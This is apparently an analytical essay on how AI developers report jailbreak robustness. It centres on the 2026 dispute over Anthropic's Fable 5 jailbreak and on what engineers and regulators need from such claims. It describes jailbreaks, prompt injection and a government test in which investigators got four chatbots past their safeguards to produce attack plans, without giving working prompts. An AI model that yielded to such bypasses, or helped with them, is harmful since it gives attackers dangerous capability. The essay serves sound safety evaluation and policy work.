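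Others changed Moussouris's view when they repeated it. According to a photo caption in Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, she found that the jailbreak was easy but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighs the risk. She had in fact denied that there was a jailbreak. The reporter on PBS said that "a lot of cybersecurity experts who have seen the report" thought the government had overreacted. But Moussouris had written that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, and that the colleagues who signed an open letter with her had not. A few more people may have read it by the time of the broadcast, but the open letter is weaker evidence about Amazon's finding than its number of signatures suggests.

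The administration's account starts from the same report. David Sacks, a White House adviser, posted that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Sacks alleged Amodei called the risk minor and refused. Sacks added that "Anthropic prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source close to Anthropic disputes that the company refused to resolve the issue. The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* quotes an official who describes hours of talks early on the Friday, and a source at Anthropic who describes a 1 p.m. call that set a 90-minute deadline and gave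 no details of the threat.

Officials ran Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic intelligence agency, and felt they had "proof", according to a White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). In *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, an 18 June report on a Chinese financial news site, 张 writes that the NSA concluded that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards.

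The NSA reportedly found that a way past the safeguards exists. That is compatible with everything Anthropic found, including that the method drew out nothing beyond what weaker models could do. Anthropic's comparison can't fully answer whether the same method would also have drawn out skills that only a Mythos-level model has, because it covers the flaws in Amazon's report. Fable 5 should have refused even that easier task, and the comparison doesn't show that it would have refused a harder one.

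On the public evidence, the jailbreak looks minor. *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* reports that Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, said other models could already find flaws of this kind. But most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic or from the expert it gave the report to. Anthropic also writes that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation consider both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary of their opinion. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't check whether the NSA saw something worse.

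Anthropic's use of the word "jailbreak" also changed. In the week of the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he called a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. By 30 June the company had a category of "minor" jailbreaks, which get past a classifier but let through only requests that are very unlikely to be harmful. These would not count as jailbreaks under the standard it applied to Pliny. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far in the minor category, including Amazon's.

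After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should and shouldn't block, and a draft severity scale. It classed fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, and finding flaws that they can't as high-risk. If Anthropic had published this list on 9 June, it and the government could at least have argued about which category Amazon's result belonged in.

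### Why the warning at launch did not settle expectations

Anthropic had said from the start that its safeguards could fail. It called complete prevention of universal jailbreaks "likely impossible" in the launch post and said it aimed to make them take enough time and resources that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. It also wrote in the card that "we do not expect that our classifiers are perfectly robust". Even so, officials treated the first credible report of a jailbreak as a reason to withdraw the model.

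One reason may be that Anthropic didn't say in its warning what it would do about a narrow jailbreak. In the card, the company promised to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak became public, but it made no such promise for narrow ones. When officials brought it a narrow one and asked for a fix, Anthropic argued about whether the problem was big enough to matter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access "rather than dismissing as isolated". The source also called the company "overly confident".

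The warning could also sound like an admission. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. The official took this as evidence that the company had been reckless, while Anthropic thought it had been candid about a limit that applies to every developer.

Anthropic's public warnings about Mythos made the second reading easier. In April it had restricted the first Mythos model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and said it would release such abilities widely only once it had safeguards that could "reliably prevent misuse". The card's figures for the model without safeguards are alarming. In a test of attacks on Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. An official who had taken this seriously could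 reason that the model was dangerous, that only the safeguards made it safe to sell, and that Amazon had just got past them.

It doesn't follow from the last step that the dangerous model was loose, because a method that unblocks one kind of routine work leaves the rest blocked. But the difference between a universal jailbreak and one that works on a single task doesn't appear until page 65 of the card. The executive summary says only that breaking the safeguards "is extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Someone who read no further couldn't tell an expected, tolerable failure from a disastrous one.

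Few people repeated the card's calmer description of the model. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which is for models that still depend on human input to complete large attacks.

This helps explain why Anthropic's best argument failed. The company repeatedly pointed out that GPT-5.5 and other models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. Anthropic was judging the jailbreak by its output, whereas officials seem to have judged it by the model that produced it. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats, because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set.

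Reports differ on whether officials wanted perfect safeguards. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that the government was insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. 张's report describes a more limited demand, that Anthropic fix this problem, keep testing its most advanced models for jailbreaks, and report what it finds, partly because government testers said they lacked the staff to track every possible jailbreak of every model. Sacks wrote that the issue "should be easily resolved", which suggests he didn't think the government was demanding the impossible. The government eventually accepted much less than perfect resistance, lifting the controls after Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique in most cases and promised officials earlier access to its models and faster reports of jailbreaks.

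Better wording might not have prevented the order, because officials had other grievances. Albergotti's source said the government suspected that a group linked to China had got into Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch, according to *Washington Post* reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise.

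The dispute also involved an executive order. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that the week before the launch, President Trump asked AI companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order on cybersecurity. Anthropic replied that the government had given "explicit approval" for the launch, but two days earlier a source close to the company had said only that the government had not objected after several notices. Not objecting is different from approving, so this time Anthropic seems to have made the familiar move from "tested by" to "approved by".

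### What "over 99%" measured

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic reported that a new classifier blocked Amazon's specific technique "in over 99% of cases". This precise claim is easily distorted when shortened. Without the words about the technique, it would mean that Fable 5 blocks 99% of jailbreaks, or 99% of hacking requests, and Anthropic claimed neither.

The card reports a broader test, in which Anthropic's automated attacker could change its approach and start again after a refusal. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8. It therefore failed on 95% of the tasks with Fable 5, but that figure isn't comparable to the 99%, which is the share of cases in which the system blocked one known method. Someone who took the 99% as general might wrongly conclude that the safeguards had improved from stopping 95% of attacks to stopping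 99%.

Anthropic didn't publish the number of cases behind the 99%, or how far the tests varied the technique. If as many as 1% of tries got through and each try were independent, someone who made 100 tries would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one response. Anthropic adds that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, so it believes the remaining danger is smaller than the rate alone suggests. The 99% figure counts against Moussouris's prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which supports her prediction that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defenders.

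Some coverage gave the government a larger role than it had claimed. A subheading in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the safeguards as "US-Approved". Anthropic had written that it worked with the government on the new classifier and that government researchers had tested it. Lifting an export control allows a company to sell its product but doesn't certify that the product is safe.

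### What each document could have said

Each replacement below uses only facts that the original writer could have had at the time. Each is also within one word of the length of the full sentence or heading it would replace, so length did not prevent better wording.

| Document | Key words as published | A version of the same length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System card, executive summary | "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" | Testers got some prohibited cyber help within hours but found no method that unblocks most tasks. |
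| Launch post | "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours" | In roughly 1,000 hours, bounty hunters attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards found two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one. |
| SecurityWeek, launch week | "failed to uncover critical bypasses" | Outside testers found no universal jailbreak for long tasks, Anthropic says, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. |
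| Anthropic's statement, 12 June | "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak" | No tester has found a jailbreak for most cyber tasks. The UK institute got single answers and some steps of longer attacks, but by launch had completed none reliably. |
| Anthropic's redeployment post, 30 June | "in over 99% of cases" | The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that does not cover any other jailbreak. |
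| Infosecurity Magazine, after redeployment | "New US-Approved Safeguards" | Fable 5 Returns With New US-Tested Safeguards |

The replacement for the executive summary would probably have helped most. It would have told officials on the first day that testers had already got something out of Fable 5, and that this was different from unlocking the whole model. They would then have seen Amazon's report as another case of a known kind.

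The officials' remarks are harder to rewrite because the writer would first have to know what the officials wanted. Sacks's statement that "this issue, while serious, should be easily resolved" could be rewritten as "Anthropic must block Amazon's method before Fable returns" or as "Fable can return once nobody can jailbreak it". Anthropic could meet the first condition in under three weeks, but no company can meet the second, as any security expert could have told the White House.

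## Stating the claim to engineers

Unlike the officials who read about Fable 5, an engineer can run a model and repeat part of the test. To do so, they need most of the base claim, because a result describes one combination of model, safeguards and attacker, and the engineer is about to build a slightly different one. The developer should give them:

- the exact version and settings, including the mode if there is more than one, as in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026)
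- which safeguards were running during the test
- the attack budget, meaning how many tries and how much time the attacker had
- results for each category of request, since a product for chemists and one for programmers attract different misuse
- the interval around each rate
- how often the grader is wrong, in both directions
- the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the safeguards block harmless requests.

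The false-alarm rate will probably affect more of the engineer's customers than the attack success rate will. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 requests are malicious, and the safeguards block all 10 along with 1% of the harmless ones. About 1,000 harmless requests are then blocked, which is 99% of all refusals. Making a model stricter can also raise the false-alarm rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts.

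### Changes that void the claim

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that evidence of a system withstanding one kind of change doesn't establish that it withstands another. They drew up 43 requirements for a robustness audit from 74 publications, then asked 128 practitioners what was missing. The replies led to one more requirement, which covers components that outside suppliers control. These components include the model itself when engineers build on someone else's.

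The most common change is probably the interface. Fable 5.1 failed eleven times as often through the programming interface as in the consumer app, and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 also did better in the app, both for single requests and in longer conversations. Protection can also vary between accounts. OpenAI makes Astra more cautious for accounts it assesses as higher risk, so an engineer who runs jailbreak tests from the company account could change how the model treats that account.

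Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the engineer's own examples, changes the model that the developer tested. It can weaken refusal training even when none of the examples is harmful. A classifier may still catch harmful requests that the model no longer refuses, but the developer's figures don't cover the classifier combined with the fine-tuned model.

When a model uses tools, people other than its users can attack it. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them when it reads the text. Alder's 0.4% does not cover these attacks. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan estimates that an attacker with 15 tries would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

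The engineer's instructions to the model matter too. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, with and without a policy that told them when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. An engineer who deleted the policy to spare users approval requests would lose much more protection with Sol, the older model.

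Test results cover only the languages the developer tested. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes tests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, so its results don't cover a product for Hindi speakers. xAI also tested jailbreaks in the user's message separately from jailbreaks in the system message, where the engineer's instructions go. An engineer who lets customers edit those instructions needs the results for system-message jailbreaks.

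Longer sessions give an attacker time to learn from refusals and allow harmful intent to emerge gradually. OpenAI notes that in its hardest conversations about self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals the intent. Results for single messages and long conversations can even support different conclusions. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, the model underlying Fable 5.1, handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

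The developer may also change the system even if the engineer changes nothing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions fail. Alder's base claim has such voiding conditions, but they cover only the company's changes and newly published jailbreaks, so a version for engineers has to add the changes that engineers make.

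### From model cards to system cards

The documents that report such limits used to be much shorter. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a one- or two-page card. Its nine sections cover the model's details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

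Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down results by group, because an average can hide a serious failure. They cite car crash tests, which began using dummies with typically female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. They also asked for a list of out-of-scope uses, inspired by the warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample warnings is specific enough for an engineer to act on: "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

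Most developers didn't write even the short version. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined about 75,000 models that were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, though those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Among the 100 most popular, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% one on evaluation. Lack of time was hardly the obstacle, since a Hugging Face employee who wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models needed about 40 minutes for each.

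Those figures predate ChatGPT, and few of the models resembled the products that large companies now sell. The large companies' system cards can run to hundreds of pages, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average developer's score for disclosure fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the index added companies and, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, changed its criteria for the first time. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 can't be due to the new companies, but some of it could be due to the new criteria.

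*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent count, covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The collection covers AI tests in general, so the figures for jailbreak tests could be better or worse. Still, if an engineer finds only one published rate, a second tester might well get a different one.

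Engineers who buy a finished agent often get even less information. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 25 of 30 agents had no published internal safety results, and only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The makers of the others may rely on the underlying model's card, which doesn't cover the tools they added.

### When the results do not support the conclusion

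A developer can publish a lot of evidence without explaining why it means the model is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman made this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published in June 2025. He was writing about tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model could do for an attacker, not jailbreaks.

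OpenAI concluded that its o3 model did not cross its high-risk threshold for biological weapons. Yet o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four tests OpenAI reported, and did well on the fourth. OpenAI didn't explain what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies tested too weakly, which makes a model look less dangerous than it is. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, performance on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. A DeepMind model's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when DeepMind allowed it several attempts. Jailbreak tests have the same weakness, since any safeguard looks effective if the testers make little effort to break it.

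Some readers raised objections in replies to the same forum post. One asked who decides what counts as a good test. Another thought Anthropic's very high thresholds were defensible, because models that do well on short tests may still fail at long real-world work, but couldn't see why Anthropic then treated one of its models as possibly dangerous and a similar one as safe. These replies weaken the complaint that the thresholds were too high, but they don't excuse a company for leaving out its reasoning, which was Stein-Perlman's main point and would be easy to fix.

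Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces validating a claim to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. An engineer can ask these about any sentence in a system card, but it is often hard to tell from the published details what the developer tested.

In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) try to fix that with a questionnaire about the test itself. Its 27 questions cover who made the test and when, what it measures, where its data came from, how it works (including who or what judges the answers), and what might make it unreliable. They also cover the test's purpose, because a test that helps developers find faults quickly may be a poor way to choose between products. Alder's company could fill in most of a factsheet from its base claim. However, Bordes and colleagues tried the questionnaire on tests of image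 recognition, coding and conversation, not on jailbreak tests, and even a fully documented test can be wrong for the engineer's product.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want developers to give customers a safety case for the model, which is a structured argument from evidence to conclusion. Customers could then build it into their own safety cases. They report that developers don't currently make model safety cases available.

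### Two current cards against the base claim

OpenAI's card for Astra and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 both contain much of what a base claim needs, but the two companies tested different things:

| Field | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | The model without production safeguards such as classifiers | Refusal rates without production safeguards, and jailbreak tests of the protected product |
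| Property | Refuses unsafe help with biology, violence and hacking | Has no jailbreak that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack |
| Threat model | AI attackers, some of which adapt during a conversation | An automated attacker and outside experts |
| Test design | Fixed prompts, half of them from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of training, and repeated adaptive attacks | A revised set of automated tasks, and roughly 74 hours of attack by Trajectory Labs |
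| Result | 91.5% refusals on cyber jailbreak tests, according to the launch post | No universal jailbreak, and 11 candidate breaks that Anthropic judged its policy to allow |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for the fixed prompts | Hours and number of requests for the outside test |
| Strength of knowledge | "Promising evidence" that robustness carries over to unfamiliar attackers | A deliberately conservative grader for harmful requests |
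| Exclusions | Ordinary traffic, which the prompts do not represent | Newly permitted requests, such as searching source code for flaws |
| Date and changes | Published on 3 September 2026 and revised on three later days that month | Older models retested after changes to the tasks and grader |

An engineer who keeps OpenAI's production classifiers can expect more protection than the refusal rates imply, but the robustness section gives no figure for the difference. Anthropic's jailbreak tests are closer to what an attacker would face. They show less about what would happen if a request got past the classifiers, so the engineer also needs the refusal rates.

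OpenAI's section on robustness doesn't list conditions that would void its claim, or give a refusal rate that would have been too low for release. An engineer should note which edition of a card they relied on, because cards can change. One of OpenAI's September revisions corrected Astra's health scores, which had come from a misconfigured test, and Google DeepMind warns in its card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) that it may update its cards.

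### How expert readers go wrong

An engineer can't tell which model is safer by comparing Astra's 91.5% with the 94.67% for Fable 5.1 through the programming interface. The first figure is for jailbreak attempts, and the second is for plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak.

Even rates from the same published comparison can measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. For each request, the paper's own method generated 392 answers and the most promising was kept, while the rival method generated only one. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would include at least one success 98% of the time. In a separate experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues asked an older model, Llama 2, 160 questions that another study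 had classed as harmful. They used no jailbreak, but asked each question 50 times with the model set to give very random answers. It answered 83% of the questions at least once.

A grader can also make two equally safe systems look different. In another of their examples, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the grader is right about 80% of answers from each. Yet the attack success rate it reports averages 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones for the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. A developer that uses one grader for several models should therefore check its errors on each model separately.

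The choice of prompts can favour the newer model. OpenAI's fixed prompts came from AI attackers that it had told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that this lowers those models' scores. The improvement from 59% to 91.5% was probably measured on these prompts. If so, some of it would have appeared even if Astra were no more robust overall, because the attackers had targeted its predecessors' weaknesses. Prompts from the attacker that OpenAI kept out of training test whether Astra can also resist unfamiliar attackers, but they don't remove this problem.

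Experts also put too much trust in a headline average. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test, averaged over queries. At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 hostile pages would fail about twice. Gray Swan's 8.5% figure doesn't contradict this, because it comes from different attacks and counts any success within 15 tries. It is more useful to an engineer whose attackers can try again. Alder's average has a similar problem. It is 0.4% overall, but it includes nine requests on which 13% of attempts succeeded.

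A third mistake is to treat a missing result as a pass. The developer may not have run the test, or may have kept the result private or published it elsewhere. According to its page *Frontier Safety*, Google DeepMind puts full results in separate safety reports and only summarises them in model cards. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, while a spokesperson said that testing had taken place and a card was "forthcoming". An engineer who can't find a result should ask the developer and treat the risk as untested until they get an answer.

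### The engineer's version

For Alder, the company could put this at the top of its technical documentation:

> When tested through the API with the classifier at its release setting, Alder 2.1 gave prohibited hacking help in 12 of 3,000 attempts (0.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1–0.8%). Correcting for successes the grader missed raises the rate to about 0.5%. We tried each of 300 requests 10 times, using known jailbreaks in English. All 12 successes came from nine requests, on which 13% of attempts worked, so we recommend limiting retries. Twenty experts with 30 hours each found no method that works on most requests, though one may exist. We have not measured false alarms or compared the tests with real use. We recommend retesting if you remove the classifier, fine-tune the model, add tools, or allow other languages or long sessions. These figures expire on 23 April 2027, or earlier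 if we change the model or classifier or someone publishes a working jailbreak. The full claim is at [link].

The configuration comes first so that an engineer using a different one knows immediately not to rely on the numbers. Engineers can use the raw count to check the percentage and compare it with their own test results. The interval is wider than the one in the base claim to allow for clustering, because few engineers would widen it themselves.

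The nine weak requests replace a breakdown by category, since the company tested only one kind of harm. They also give the engineer a reason to limit retries. On a weak request, an attacker has about a 76% chance of success in ten tries but 35% in three, so suspending an account after a few refusals helps. An attacker can get around this by opening new accounts, so the advice to limit retries comes without a promise that it will stop an attack.

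The passage avoids the term "universal jailbreak" and describes what the experts were looking for, because engineers may know one of the other definitions. It leaves out the 14% upper bound on the share of experts who might succeed, because an engineer would probably take the same precautions without it and the words "though one may exist" prevent the worst misreading. A security team that expects skilled attackers should get the number.

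The list of changes is longer than the list of exclusions in the base claim. The company never claimed that its result covered fine-tuned models, added tools or long sessions, but an engineer could easily assume that the result covered them.

The base claim has no false-alarm rate because the company tested only prohibited requests. The company should measure that rate and add it to the claim. Until then, engineers can send Alder a few hundred harmless requests from their own product. If it blocks none of 300, the true false-alarm rate for requests like those is probably below 1%.

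## Stating the claim to regulators

Unlike an engineer, who decides about one product and can test it again, a regulator decides on behalf of everyone a model might harm, including people who have never used it. Regulators usually have to rely on someone else's test. Besides Alder's 0.4%, they need to know how much harm to expect, how much of it would happen without Alder, whether the problem is growing, and what result should make somebody act.

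### From a rate to expected harm

Suppose Alder's company estimates that people make 50,000 prohibited attempts a month. At a success rate of 0.4%, about 200 would succeed, and the original 95% interval gives a range of about 105 to 350. Correcting for the successes the grader missed raises the estimate to about 250. Also allowing for clustering widens the range to roughly 100 to 500.

These numbers hold only if real attackers resemble the ones in the test. A phrase like "under representative conditions" would hide that assumption. The company should say why the assumption might be wrong and whether the true number would then be higher or lower. Many real attempts are probably crude requests with no jailbreak, which would make it lower. But attackers also share what works, which would make it higher. If a tenth of the attempts came from people who knew about the nine weak requests, those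 5,000 attempts alone would produce about 670 successes, and the monthly total would be about 850.

The 50,000 is uncertain too, because the company presumably counts the attempts its safeguards block and so misses any that succeed unnoticed. If it blocked 50,000 attempts, about 200 more could have succeeded (at a success rate of 0.4%) or about 5,600 (at 10%). A steady number of blocked attempts is therefore poor evidence of safety.

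To estimate the expected harm, an official has to multiply the number of successes by three factors: the share that give attackers something they couldn't have got elsewhere, the share of those that lead to an attack, and the average damage per attack. If 10% of the 200 successes give attackers something they couldn't have got elsewhere, one in 50 of those leads to an attack, and an attack costs $500,000 on average, the expected harm is $200,000 a month. The company can estimate the number of successes and test for the first factor. It can only guess at the other two, and police or insurers may know more about them.

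An average can also hide a rare disaster. If one attack in 1,000 did $5 billion of damage, the expected harm would be about 11 times as high, but an official who watched for a year would probably see no sign of it.

The trend in monthly successes depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If the company halved the rate to 0.2% while attempts tripled to 150,000 a month, it could truthfully say the model had become more robust even though monthly successes rose from 200 to 300. It should also report how many accounts the successes came from, because anywhere from one person to 200 people could be responsible for 200 successes.

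### Four covert tests

Regulators can learn little from a rate per answer, as a recent government investigation shows. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), all four produced feasible information for planning an attack, two for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform's safeguards responded, such as by refusing or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them and had a plan from each platform in under 12 hours. They then checked parts of the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

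*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that three of the 325 ChatGPT responses it reviewed fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9%. OpenAI graded the responses itself, and a stricter grader might have failed more of them. GAO found that the conversations as a whole had still yielded enough to plan an attack. An attacker can build a plan out of many answers that each look acceptable. Alder's test also grades each answer separately, so it would miss an attacker who worked this way.

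GAO's result is not a success rate either. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators tested each platform once and didn't disclose which one produced which plan, so readers can't use the results to rank the platforms. Even if the four tests were independent trials of a single system, four successes would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 47%. The plans also had flaws. According to Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), one plan put roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls around its targets.

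Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings, but didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring, but measuring the improvement would require another round of tests.

The finding most useful to a regulator is that the information wasn't new, but the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months, according to GAO's web page for the report. All four tests used AI, so "weeks or months" is presumably an estimate. A company that writes "Alder reveals nothing that isn't already public" could therefore be right even if Alder saved an attacker a month of work. A regulator should ask what an attacker could learn without the model and how long it would take.

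### What the law requires developers to disclose

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required some disclosure from frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including basic facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The section doesn't prescribe how to present the results, so a company could probably comply without giving the number of attempts or the attacker it assumed.

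The same section bans a developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone doesn't excuse an unreasonable claim. A dated base claim would help a company show what it knew when it made a statement. A bill analysis by the California Assembly shows that legislators added this exception late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

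One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban gives companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk. That is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. It is weaker for large developers' reports, because the law requires those developers to summarise their risk assessments, and the good-faith exception protects reasonable statements that turn out to be wrong.

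A bigger limitation is how little counts as catastrophic. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escape its developer's control. Risk from information that is otherwise public doesn't count. By that definition, a false statement about Alder helping human hackers would probably fall outside the ban, and so would one about the bombing plans GAO obtained. (Consumer-protection law may still apply.)

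New York's reports closely resemble California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists a ban on false or misleading statements among the rules for all frontier developers. The law firm Davis Polk notes a good-faith exception for what large developers say about their own safety frameworks. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But New York's list of incidents covers only actual harm, loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way. A developer could therefore learn of a universal jailbreak from a researcher before anyone uses it and have no duty under this rule to tell the state.

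The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a robustness claim, but mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to people who try to manipulate the system. Article 13 requires instructions that state the level the provider tested and users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. These articles would cover Alder only as part of a high-risk system.

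The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. These conditions serve the same purpose as the voiding conditions in Alder's base claim.

### Two scales for severity

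None of these laws gives officials a way to describe how serious a particular jailbreak is. During the Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026, CNAS proposed that the government judge each one on four axes:

- universality: whether it works for one prompt, for many in one domain, or across several domains
- depth: whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out with tools
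- unlocks: how dangerous the resulting help is, compared with what is already available
- diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It also has four axes:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
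- breadth: how many different tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

Adding the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it.

A harmless example shows how the proposals differ. Suppose a teacher posts a prompt online that gets Alder to find a flaw in a practice website built for students. The prompt works in a single message and only on that flaw, which free scanning tools also find.

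| What an official asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's axes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does an attacker gain? | Capability gain: 0, so scoring stops here | Unlocks: lowest |
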